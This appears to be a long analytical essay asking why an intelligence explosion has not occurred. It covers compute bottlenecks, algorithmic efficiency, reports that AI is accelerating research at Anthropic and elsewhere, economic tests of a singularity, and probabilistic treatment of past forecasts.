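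Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu took the ratio of research to training in OpenAI's use of computing power in 2024, one to three, and applied it to every company in every year. The second method therefore assumes that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, and they warn that this could make its result badly wrong. In the first method, σ fell from above 1 to 0.89 when they calculated the price of computation another way. They call this result qualitatively similar, but when σ is below 1, progress has a maximum speed.

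### Forethought's reply on workarounds

Davidson had already answered much of this argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a reply to Epoch AI. Epoch had pointed out that σ is about 0.7 in American manufacturing, and at that value unlimited researchers could make AI progress only about six times as fast. Davidson objects that such studies compare workplaces where the ratio of labor to equipment varies about twofold, while an explosion would increase the amount of thinking many thousandfold. The studies also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. The sixfold limit also depends on giving research labor and chips equal starting weights. If chips had only a fifth of the weight, the same σ would allow a speedup of more than fifty times.

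Davidson's most important point is that researchers need chips only to run experiments. If better algorithms halve the computation an experiment takes, the same chips can run twice as many experiments. Researchers with plenty of time to think could also find mistakes before starting a run, stop unpromising runs early, and learn more from each result. They could test ideas on small models and extrapolate, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power.

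A skeptic can reply that only experiments close to the size of the largest models count, and that better algorithms do not allow more of these experiments because the largest models also grow. Davidson answers that the number of such experiments has fallen sharply over the past ten years, since the biggest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This is good evidence against a σ near zero, at which having fewer large experiments would have slowed progress however many researchers joined the field. It is weaker evidence against a σ of 0.8 or 0.9, because rapid growth in the number of researchers could have made up for part of the loss.

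On the other hand, growing computing power may have given researchers easy discoveries. Forethought's earlier report notes that whenever chips made a new size of model possible, researchers could look for algorithms that worked only at that size. With a fixed stock of chips, they would have to keep searching at sizes that others had already explored.

Davidson thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. In that range, scarce chips would hardly slow the early stages of an explosion but could well stop the later ones. He gives a 10–40% chance that AI could gain the equivalent of a hundred-thousandfold increase in training computation within a year, without new hardware. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a later paper by Davidson and Houlden, puts the chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into less than one at about 60%, and more than ten years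 at about 20%. On these estimates, which are judgments rather than measurements, an explosion would most likely end after a few years' worth of progress.

Other models rely on assumptions about whether hardware limits improvement. Tadepalli leaves shortages of chips for training and experiments to future research, so the result that 49% of simulations ended in an explosion does not reflect them. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that investment in computing power drives algorithmic progress, which rules out a software-only explosion.

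The most direct evidence about bottlenecks is not public. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that revealing the causes of the speedup could help others go faster.

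### How much progress comes from algorithms

An explosion on existing chips would have to come from better algorithms, and algorithms have improved quickly. Forethought cites OpenAI's finding that the computation needed to train an image-recognition program to a given standard fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed for language models halved every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a range of five to fourteen months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and colleagues, combines many tests into a single scale of ability to compare models that were never given the same test. It estimates that efficiency improved about sixfold a year, which is a halving about every four and a half months.

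Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 4, 2026) that better algorithms have contributed most of the recent growth in ability. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most capable, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) also reports.

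Kaplan compares models by their *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any further training, and by their scores on an index of ability. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures for several OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

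GPT-4.5 was the best of the four at predicting text, but o1 and o3 scored higher because OpenAI had trained them further with *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for good results. Developers can therefore make large gains without a better pretrained model.

Companies may still need more chips to make the same gains. Reinforcement learning itself takes a lot of computation, and the figure of 10²⁶ operations covers only the training of one model, not the experiments that showed the company how to train it. Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. All these estimates come from years when companies were buying more chips, and nobody has tried to keep up the pace without buying more.

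### Experiments that take calendar time

Kevin Kelly's objection in The Technium applies beyond AI research. He calls the belief that enough intelligence can solve problems by thought alone "thinkism". He argues that no mind could work out how cells age by reading everything published about them, because much of the necessary data does not exist yet. Collecting it takes time because cells grow and die at their own pace. Likewise, physicists a thousand times more intelligent than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Kelly accepts that AI will speed up science, but he does not expect a rush of discoveries within days of its arrival.

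A reader replied that scientists increasingly experiment on detailed computer models, where the experiment is a kind of thinking. Kelly's essay had already answered that someone must check the model against the real thing, which takes time. Research on proteins partly supports both views. Finding a protein's shape by experiment used to take months or years. DeepMind's AlphaFold can predict the shapes of most proteins without a new experiment for each one, but it learned to do this from more than 100,000 shapes that laboratories had determined over several decades.

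*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) simulates programs that make discoveries by choosing ideas and testing them. The more intelligent programs were more likely to choose the best idea available. A program that always chose the best idea was at most ten times as fast as one that did so a tenth of the time. It still needed 902 units of time when tests were slow, as in a laboratory, compared with 9.4 when tests were a hundred times as fast, as on a computer. The result follows largely from the simulation's design, because even the more intelligent programs could not invent a faster test or run several at once.

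Most AI experiments run on computers, so they don't have to wait for slow cells or colliders. This matters for Felten's question because it makes AI research mostly quick. Kelly's argument is weaker against machines that design better programs than against Vinge's expectation that the human era could end within days of the decisive event, or the giant strides in medicine that Good expected. It also applies to chip manufacturing, where Jed's experience at Intel supports it.

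Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that even research inside computers depends on the outside world. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. Reed argues that AI gets good at what it can practice, and that for most jobs there is nothing to practice on. The internet contains plenty of advice about running a company but few step-by-step records of anyone doing it. Training a model on such text is like teaching a program chess from commentary without showing it any games. A data center full of machine researchers would therefore improve their successors' test scores without knowing whether the successors had become any better at real work. To find out, the researchers would have to try the successors on real work in the outside world.

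One reply is that machines could learn from much less data. Reed answers that this does not help if the relevant data does not exist. Simulations could supply some, but he thinks they cannot supply what customers or voters will want, because people reveal that only when they choose. A better reply is that the machines need not know everything before they leave the data center, if they have learned to learn very quickly once outside. Reed doubts that they could develop this skill without a wide range of real problems to test it on. His doubt is reasonable, but people enter professions that did not exist when their brains evolved, so practice at one set of problems can prepare a mind for very different ones.

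Reed also makes an exception for programming, where the text is the work itself and AI companies are their own customers. The exception matters because an intelligence explosion depends on AI getting better at AI research. If Reed is right, machines could become extremely good at improving AI software and still be mediocre at curing diseases, running companies or even choosing research directions. Ord similarly argues that a program's efficiency could rise quickly while its abilities stayed limited in every field where nobody can automatically score the results.

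### Scarce chips and an explosion within days

Scarce hardware explains quite well why the Singularity has not happened yet. No computer of the 1980s could have trained a modern language model, even if Lenat had known how. Proponents who base their dates on the growth of computing power, as Vinge and Kurzweil do, can say that machines were too weak for most of the time since Good wrote. The answer is also consistent with the view that an explosion would last for years while companies build more factories and power stations.

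This answer fits Bostrom's fast takeoff much less well. Someone who says that a lack of chips has prevented an explosion so far would need to explain how one could run its course in days on the chips already installed. Nobody can build a chip factory in a few days, so chips would still be scarce.

The further explanation has to be efficiency. Suppose that a machine researcher needs a thousand times as many chips as a company owns. If algorithms become six times as efficient every year, the company can run one after almost four years without buying more chips, and a thousand of them less than four years after that. It would then have more chips than it needs to run one, a surplus that proponents call a *hardware overhang*. On this account, chips really were scarce until programs improved, so the two claims no longer contradict each other.

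But the overhang explains only how many machine researchers could start work at once. To finish an explosion within days, they would also need to complete many rounds of improvement, and a single large training run now takes longer than that. Anyone who expects a fast takeoff must therefore expect either a way to improve models substantially without retraining them, or training runs that have already shrunk from months to hours. Shortening training runs that much would first require a long series of efficiency gains, which outsiders could notice as companies trained comparable models in less and less time.

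## Whether the explosion has already begun

The answers so far are attempts to explain why no intelligence explosion has happened. A proponent can instead argue that one is already under way, and that few people have noticed because its early part looks like ordinary progress.

### Who says so, and in what sense

Michael Morehouse, the reader who told Felten that the Singularity began with Turing, compared it to the Cambrian explosion, when many of the main groups of animals first appeared. In his comment on the Princeton CITP blog, he pointed out that an observer living through the Cambrian would have seen nothing explosive, although life followed completely different rules afterward. The same reasoning could put the start even earlier, at the shift to industry. In Hanson's record of economic growth, the economy then began to double about 60 times faster, a far bigger change than any computers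 have brought.

The best-known claim of this kind came in June 2025, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started". He conceded that AI was not yet rewriting its own code without people, but called the tools that help researchers build better AI "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He also described a second loop, in which AI earns money that pays for more data centers to run more AI. Fortune (2025) reported a heated debate about the claim on social media and said that new research might support it.

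Altman wrote that progress always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, but that "it's one smooth curve". This describes exponential growth well, but an exponential curve looks that way from every point, in 1960 as much as in 2025, so no point on it can be the start of the takeoff he claims. For a takeoff to have started, the growth rate must have risen. His main evidence was scientists' reports that AI had made them two or three times as productive. In METR's trial that year, experienced programmers also believed that AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down.

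Other companies have since made similar claims. In October 2025 Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark wrote that AI was not yet improving itself but was improving "bits of the next AI", Scientific American reports. A year later, according to *2027*, a post in therandomarchivist's personal newsletter, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI [recursive self-improvement] treadmill". Two weeks after that, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI was already speeding up the company's training and releases. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports that Anthropic told its future investors it might "imminently" meet its definition of progress dramatically accelerated by AI.

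People also mean different things by recursive self-improvement. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) defines it as AI systems helping to train their successors. The Indian Express uses the term for a system designing and developing its successor without human intervention. It has clearly begun by Willison's definition, but not by the newspaper's.

*Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI, makes a similar distinction. It uses the term *weak recursion* for a technology that is a key input into its own production, and notes that AI researchers have long used AI to improve AI. That is correct, but since weak recursion went on for decades without an explosion, it cannot show that one has started.

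### Telling the start of an explosion from steady growth

Suppose that the ability of AI, on some agreed scale, takes seven months to double, and that each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The doublings take 7 months, 6.3, 5.7 and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into 70 months. The table compares this finite-time curve with an exponential that doubles every six months:

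| Months (*t*) | Exponential: 2^(*t*/6) | Finite-time: 1/(1 − *t*/70)^6.58 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 4 | 3.4 |
| 24 | 16 | 16 |
| 36 | 64 | 116 |
| 48 | 256 | about 2,000 |
| 60 | 1,024 | about 360,000 |
| 70 | about 3,250 | infinite |

The curves stay within 14% of each other for the first two years. Individual AI models deviate from any smooth trend by more than that, so nobody could tell from the totals which curve applied.

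Someone who measured the pace accurately would do better. After two years, a doubling on the finite-time curve takes less than five months instead of seven. But a single improvement in training methods could also cut the doubling time from seven months to five, and growth might then continue steadily at the new pace. In an explosion, the pace has to keep rising. On the finite-time curve, the pace doubles after 35 months, again after another 17.5, and a third time less than nine months later.

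Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tried to distinguish these possibilities using four measures: METR's time horizons, which are the lengths of the tasks that models complete half the time; the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score; an index of mathematics tests; and an index from WeirdML, a set of programming problems. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a definite date. They fitted each curve only to the earlier data and judged it mainly by how well it predicted the next six months.

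Three of the four measures showed clear acceleration. The best predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. However, several accelerating curves also predicted individual measures well, and the researchers could not determine a growth rate. The data were therefore consistent with a single increase in pace, but too sparse to rule out a pace that keeps rising.

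The WeirdML benchmark showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this may be because it gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the work that companies had been training models to do. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would have been hard to detect.

### A straight line on one scale is an exponential on another

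Some readers objected to Felten's chess graph because they thought a steady rise in Elo was really an exponential rise in quality. In his Princeton CITP post, Felten agreed that one could define a second rating, ExpElo, by exponentiating Elo. Elo predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings and ExpElo from their ratio, but the two systems make exactly the same predictions.

A lead of 100 Elo points corresponds to odds of about 1.8 to 1, so a gain of 50 points multiplies the odds by about 1.33. A program that gains 50 Elo points a year therefore improves by 33% a year in ExpElo. After thirty years it has gained 1,500 Elo points, and its ExpElo is roughly 5,600 times higher.

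Felten preferred Elo because chess officials had adopted it long before anyone used it to argue about AI, and because the US Chess Federation divides players into classes that are each 200 Elo points wide. These are good reasons to think Elo matches how chess players think about skill, but they don't show that each 50-point gain requires an equal increase in intelligence, which is what Felten needed to draw conclusions about machines that design machines.

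Most of the contrast between the two best-known graphs of recent AI progress also comes from the choice of axis. METR's time horizons double at fairly regular intervals, so they seem to shoot upwards on a linear axis, whereas Epoch's index rises in a straighter line. When Epoch's researchers compared the two, they took the logarithm of the time horizons, which turned them into a roughly straight line as well.

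Neither axis is obviously the right one. Time horizons have a concrete unit, hours of skilled human work. But if they measured ability directly, each doubling would be a bigger advance than all the progress before it, going back to the first computers. Epoch's index avoids this oddity, but the size of its points depends on the statistical model that estimates ability from test scores.

The choice of scale affects a sudden change of pace much less than it affects the general shape of a curve. If progress doubled in speed overnight, the curve would become twice as steep on any smooth scale, because rescaling stretches the curve equally just before and just after the change. But a gradual acceleration can disappear on a logarithmic scale. So Epoch's finding that progress sped up when reasoning models arrived is stronger evidence than the upward sweep of METR's graph.

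The apparent acceleration could still be partly an effect of the tests. If harder tasks separate good models from mediocre ones more sharply than easy tasks do, scores will rise faster once models reach the harder ones, even if the models improve at the same speed as before. *METR Time Horizons* reports that horizons have recently doubled about every 3.5 months, or grown tenfold a year, compared with every seven months in METR's original estimate. It notes that METR's choice of tasks, which are all programming tasks, may have caused the difference, but that Epoch's index also began rising about twice as fast in early 2024. The agreement is some evidence that the acceleration is real, but both measures depend heavily on programming or mathematics, where companies can check answers automatically and train models to get more of them right.

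### Causes of the recent acceleration

Faster progress is evidence of an intelligence explosion only if AI is causing the speedup. The acceleration of 2024 more likely came from new methods that people developed. Over a few months, companies began to use much more reinforcement learning and to give models more computing power for each answer.

Proponents have better evidence for 2026, because METR's report of November 5 attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. METR estimated that the pace had doubled since the period from March 2024 to October 2025, though according to Infobae the true figure could be as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. On Anthropic's own benchmark index, the increase was 1.9-fold, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR warned that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks with easily checked answers, and that progress between 2023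 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* also mentions some disagreement within METR's team.

The acceleration is easiest to see in models that the public cannot use. An earlier Anthropic document put it at 1.7-fold, and the estimate rose to 1.9 when METR added newer unreleased models. Zvi considers the acceleration obvious, but accepts that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model, with no lasting change of pace. Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that this jump might have come from an unusually large increase in training computation that Anthropic could not repeat. METR was later confident that training computation had not started to grow faster, which counts against this as the main explanation.

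But companies buy chips for more than training. *Iron Makes Iron* reports that some skeptics, reacting to METR's study, thought Anthropic's progress came from spending on computing power that was growing even faster than its models' abilities. Both findings could be true if the extra chips went to experiments and to running AI agents. In that case it is hard to say how much of the speedup AI caused, because agents can only help as much as the company can afford to run them. Proponents can reply that Altman's second loop covers this, since AI earns the money that pays for the chips. So far, though, investors have supplied much of that money in advance.

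Companies are also buying more human expertise. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes an industry, now worth about $10 billion, that hires specialists to design practice tasks for AI. A finance expert might build a realistic simulation of a company takeover, with documents, spreadsheets and rules for judging success. AI companies buy thousands of these exercises. The essay nevertheless argues that "a crude form of recursive improvement" has begun, because AI agents increasingly help produce the exercises, for instance by interviewing the experts. It also notes that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and had an interest in appearing to accelerate.

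METR thought that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, and that AI's contribution grew afterwards. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic broadly agreed in the statement that ETV Bharat printed. He wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much". He also wrote that METR had concluded AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training by itself.

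We can use METR's range to estimate the multiplication factor *k* as before. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, as METR estimated, a pace of 1.3 times the old one implies a *k* of about 0.2, and a pace of 3 times implies about 0.5. Even at the top of the range, the loop is well below the threshold of 1, as Naam also concluded. But these estimates are for one moment, and *k* has probably risen a good deal since 2024.

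### Few signs of it outside the AI companies

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that a takeoff has started or soon will. Their view still allows for AI to have enormous effects, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too. In *AGI is not a milestone*, an essay from the same year, they argue that there is no level of ability at which AI will suddenly transform the world.

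"AI as Normal Technology" argues that AI affects people only when someone puts it to use, which takes much longer than developing it. A September 2025 guide to the paper explains why it hardly mentioned recursive self-improvement. According to the guide, the main obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie outside the AI, in organizations, laws and habits, so a better technical design cannot remove them. The guide also says that readers should not become more skeptical of this view after a new breakthrough, or less skeptical after a disappointing product.

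Someone could accept everything in METR's report about faster progress on benchmarks and still deny that a Singularity is under way, because the term refers to a change in human life. Good's intelligence explosion, by contrast, could in principle take place inside a few data centers while life elsewhere stayed much the same.

Narayanan addressed that possibility more directly in 2026, after Anthropic published its chart of how much research Claude does. He argued that people who saw an intelligence explosion in the chart were skipping several steps. A company can delegate a task to AI without automating it, automate the task without automating the whole process, and automate the process without making faster progress. He gave the example of programming, where many people had expected a year earlier that software output would explode once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many companies have since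 reached that point, and according to Narayanan they release software moderately faster, with no clear improvement for its users.

He also worries that research could suffer from what he calls the production-progress paradox, in which individual researchers produce more while their field as a whole advances more slowly. AI could make this worse, because researchers who all consult the same few models may end up with similar ideas. METR's report is partial evidence against this at Anthropic, since METR found faster progress for the company as a whole and not just more output from individual employees. But METR measured progress by benchmarks, and Narayanan argues that researchers recognize real progress only in retrospect.

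The Yale economist William Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, proposed a way to look for an explosion in economic statistics. In his model, computers get cheaper and better very quickly while everything else improves slowly. If information can easily replace other inputs or products, spending shifts towards it and growth speeds up, perhaps enormously. If it cannot, even rapid improvements in computing eventually stop mattering to the economy. Nordhaus defined the singularity as the time when the economy grows by more than 20% a year, and derived seven signs of its approach. These are his results for the United States:

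| Sign of an approaching singularity | What the data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spending shifts to fast-improving industries | No such shift | Negative |
| Productivity growth speeds up | 1.3% a year on average from 1949 to 2014, with no acceleration | Negative |
| Capital gets a growing share of income | Up nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital goods get cheaper ever faster, relative to wages | Down 1.5% a year in the 1990s but 0.5% after 2000 | Negative |
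| Capital grows much faster than output | Capital fell slightly relative to output | Negative |
| Information technology becomes a larger share of capital | Intellectual property rose from 2.8% in 1960 to 6.4% in 2012 | Positive |
| Wages rise faster | Up 2.0% a year in the 1990s but 1.1% after 2000 | Negative |

Even the two positive signs pointed to a distant date. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital receives about 80% of all income. If the trend since 2000 continued, capital's share would reach that level around 2100, give or take twenty years. The share of information technology would take more than a century to get high enough.

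These figures end before the arrival of large language models. Companies have since spent so heavily on data centers that information technology has probably become a larger part of the capital stock, which would strengthen one of the positive signs. But the American economy still grows by only a few percent in an ordinary year, and there is no sign that growth is about to reach 20%.

The tests also leave out the mechanism Good described. *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, points out that growth in Nordhaus's model accelerates only because capital takes over a growing share of the economy, while the rate of innovation stays constant. The post counts four of six predictions as failures, leaving out the one about spending, and stresses that this is far from the only possible model. If AI began to design better AI, computing would improve faster and faster,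 but the effect might take years to appear in national statistics. The tests are therefore good evidence against the claim that the Singularity has been transforming the economy since Turing's time, but they provide little evidence about whether an explosion began in AI research in 2025 or 2026.

### An explosion without a sudden break

Felten asked his question in January 2018. If the explosion began with Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025, he was right that it had not happened yet, and a proponent still has to explain why it did not start in the previous sixty years. Something must have been missing, such as strong enough feedback, cheap enough chips or programs that could do a researcher's work, so this version of the answer depends on one of the earlier ones.

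An earlier starting date avoids that problem, but it means counting steady growth as an explosion. Computing power doubled at a fairly constant rate for half a century after Turing, and economic growth did not speed up either. Good meant something different by the word, since he required science to advance far faster than ever before. Morehouse could reply that the fast part is still to come. But unless the reply includes a date for the speed-up, someone could have given it in 1970 and could give it again in 2070.

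The answer also makes it harder to believe in the sudden break Vinge imagined. If the explosion has already begun and experts cannot agree on whether they saw it start, there was not much of a break. A proponent can still expect extremely fast growth at the end, because a finite-time curve also starts gently. In the table above, almost all of the growth comes in the last year. For the same reason, the calm so far does not support Altman's hope that AI will develop "smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully".

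The claim that the explosion began in late 2025 can be tested fairly soon. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled in the year to October 2026. On a finite-time curve like the one in the table, each doubling of the pace takes half as long as the one before, so the next should come by about April 2027 and the one after by July. If Anthropic is still improving its models at only about twice the old rate by then, AI will have given it a large but limited boost, as other useful tools have given other industries.

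## How much the absence of an explosion proves

Felten treats the absence of an explosion as evidence against the theory. The strength of that evidence depends on how confidently the theory's supporters expected an explosion by now. Good, Vinge and Kurzweil all gave dates, and their exact wording helps show how confident they were.

### What the dated forecasts promised

Good wrote in 1965 that it was "more probable than not" that people would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and that it would lead to an intelligence explosion. Nobody built one, so the forecast failed. But "more probable than not" may mean a probability only slightly above 50%, and forecasts made at that probability should fail almost half the time. The failure also isn't evidence of what an ultraintelligent machine would do, since nobody has had one to observe.

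Vinge began his 1993 paper by claiming that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. *AI and the doomsday scenario*, a skeptical essay from 2026, therefore counts the forecast as three years overdue. Later in the paper, however, Vinge mentions the writer Charles Platt's complaint that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. To keep his own deadline from shifting, Vinge added that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, which is still four years away.

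The "event" in that sentence is the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, which Vinge did not define precisely. He counted people working closely with computers as one route to it, and thought that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test. By such a loose standard, the event had nearly happened in 1993, and no runaway followed. *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007) sets a much stricter standard that no machine yet meets, requiring creatures that surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension".

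In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil predicted the Singularity for 2045, when he expected a year's new machine intelligence to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. He kept that date in a Science Friday interview about a later book. The research project AI Impacts finds it unclear why the Singularity should require a factor of a billion. Kurzweil expected machines to match human intelligence by about 2030, and they might well transform the world soon after that. If so, 2045 is better read as a latest date than as a prediction of the year.

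Kurzweil's 2045 forecast cannot be tested yet, but some of his others can. He expected biotechnology to peak in the 2010s, when people would be able to overcome most major diseases and dramatically slow aging, but they could do neither. This medical forecast relied on his general argument that the exponential improvement of information technology would carry over to everything important, so the forecast's failure is some evidence against the argument behind the 2045 date.

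### Which versions of the theory lose

Evidence favors whichever theory made it more likely. Suppose the chance of an explosion by now was 90% if using computers to improve computers is enough to start one, but 5% if machines must first do all the research. The chance of *no* explosion by now was then 10% on the first version of the theory and 95% on the second.

Someone who first thought the two versions equally likely should multiply each starting probability by the chance, under that version, of what actually happened. That gives 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05 for the first version and 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 for the second. Dividing each result by their sum gives about 10% for the first and about 90% for the second.

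This calculation assumes that one of the two versions is right. Adding the possibility that no explosion will ever happen gives:

| View | Probability at the start | Chance of no explosion by now | Probability now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers improving computers is enough | 33% | 10% | 5% |
| Machines must do all the research | 33% | 95% | 46% |
| There will never be an explosion | 33% | 100% | 49% |

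The combined probability of the two versions that predict an explosion falls from 67% to 51%. The whole drop comes from the first version, and the second becomes more likely than it was at the start. The past sixty years provide little evidence for choosing between the second version and the view that there will never be an explosion, because an explosion by now was unlikely under either.

That would change if machines took over all the research. If the second version implied a 90% chance of an explosion within ten years of that point, and the ten years passed without one, its odds against the "never" view would fall from about 1:1 to about 1:10.

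All these probabilities are invented, and it is easy to choose the starting ones with hindsight. The requirement of full automation may seem natural today partly because the simpler version has failed. If a fair observer in 1965 would have given the simpler version 90% and the version requiring full automation only 10%, the two would now be about equally likely. But the requirement isn't purely an afterthought, because Good's 1965 definition already came close to it.

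### The rule of succession

Another way to use the record is Laplace's *rule of succession*, a formula for estimating the chance of something that has not happened yet. It assumes the event has the same unknown chance every year, and that every value of this chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. After *N* years without the event, its chance in the next year is 1/(*N* + 2). The chance that it happens at least once in the next *m* years is *m*/(*N* + *m* + 1).

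No explosion happened in the 61 years from 1965 to 2025. The rule therefore gives a 1/63 chance, or about 1.6%, of an explosion in 2026, and about 14% for the following ten years.

These figures have a serious fault because the rule behind them starts with too high a chance of success. Before any years have passed, it gives a 50% chance in the first year and a 91% chance within ten. A reader of Good's paper who applied it in 1965 would have thought an explosion that year as likely as not. Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), dealt with this problem when forecasting a different event, the arrival of AI that can do virtually any mental task as well and as cheaply as a person. Davidson looked at how long other ambitious technologies had taken and chose a first-year chance of 1/300 as a central value. After *n* years without success, the chance for the next year is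 1/(300 + *n*).

The table applies both methods to an intelligence explosion, with five possible starting dates:

| Counting from | Years to 2025 | Laplace, next year | Laplace, next ten years | Starting from 1/300, next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800, Industrial Revolution | 226 | 0.4% | 4% | 0.19% |
| 1956, start of AI as a field | 70 | 1.4% | 12% | 0.27% |
| 1965, Good's paper | 61 | 1.6% | 14% | 0.28% |
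| 2000, computing power of a brain becomes affordable | 26 | 3.6% | 27% | 0.31% |
| 2023, language models start rewriting programs | 3 | 20% | 71% | 0.33% |

Laplace's rule gives a probability of an explosion in the next year that varies fiftyfold depending on when we start counting, and people disagree about the starting date. If better tools making better tools is enough to cause an explosion, we should start in 1800 or earlier. If the process needs machine researchers, we should start much later, because it has had very little time to produce an explosion.

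With a first-year chance of 1/300, the starting date and the absence of an explosion both matter much less. Sixty-one years without an explosion reduce the yearly chance only from 0.33% to 0.28%. Davidson similarly concluded about AI in general that decades of failure are weak evidence against success in the next fifteen years or so, and that anyone who thinks success in that period very unlikely must have expected from the start that it would take centuries.

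Years may also be the wrong thing to count. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out that a very early starting date would give researchers in ancient times the same yearly chance of success as researchers today. Davidson reduced this problem by giving more weight to years with larger populations or faster economic growth. He also tried counting each 1% increase in the total work done by AI researchers, or in the computation used for the largest AI system. Both were growing quickly, so the central estimate for 2036 rose from 4% to 8% with the first measure and to 15% with the second.

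None of these methods takes into account how close the necessary conditions are to being met. If a pot of water has not boiled for nine minutes, Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 11 chance that it will boil in the tenth. But the chance is much higher if a thermometer shows that the water is at 98°C, and practically zero if it is at 20°C. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* objects that the rule treats the years as independent, although improving technology presumably makes advanced AI more likely over time. In his reply to Chollet, which MIRI published, Yudkowsky gives the example of a coin that alternates between heads and tails. The rule puts the chance of heads on the next toss at about 50% because it counts the results and ignores their order, while a person who notices the pattern can be almost certain of the next result.

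The multiplication factor *k* and the share of AI research that machines do are the best available indicators of whether an intelligence explosion is approaching. The 2026 estimates for Anthropic put *k* well below 1, although Claude was leading a fast-growing share of the research. These estimates do not show that *k* will ever reach 1, but they are much more informative about the next few years than the absence of an intelligence explosion in 1970.

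### Can the theory fail a test?

Critics have long complained that nothing seems to count against the theory. When a predicted date passes, someone proposes a later one. When a self-improving program stops improving, proponents reply that it was the wrong kind of program or that its feedback was too weak. Vinge's comparison of the Singularity with a black hole adds to the problem. *AI and the doomsday scenario* explains that an observer can cross the edge of a black hole without feeling anything, and that nobody might be able to tell when a superintelligence had appeared. If so, no observation made today could disprove a claim that the Singularity has already happened.

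The complaint about dates applies better to proponents as a group than to individuals. Kurzweil has kept the same date for two decades. Vinge's moved closer: according to the same essay, he allowed a hundred years in 1983 and only thirty in 1993. But when one forecast fails, people tend to turn to someone else's later one, and the general idea seems to lose no credibility. It should lose some each time, as the two explosive versions together did in the table. The 1960 forecast of infinite population at least named a year, so it could be proved wrong.

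A proponent can avoid the complaint by saying in advance what would count against the theory. Vinge did so in his 2007 talk, although he still thought the Singularity was the most likely non-catastrophic future. He described an "Age of Failed Dreams", in which people never learn to write software that makes full use of their hardware. Large software projects would fail more and more spectacularly, especially attempts at total automation. Demand for advanced chips would drop and manufacturers would slow down, so Moore's Law would fail even with no physical barrier in sight. By 2040, aging enthusiasts would be wondering why the Singularity had not happened.

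So far, the opposite has happened. AI writes a large share of new software, and companies cannot get enough advanced chips. Vinge's expectation has therefore passed a test it could have failed. This is only weak evidence for a coming explosion, though, because someone who regards AI as a normal technology could also have expected better software and strong demand for chips.

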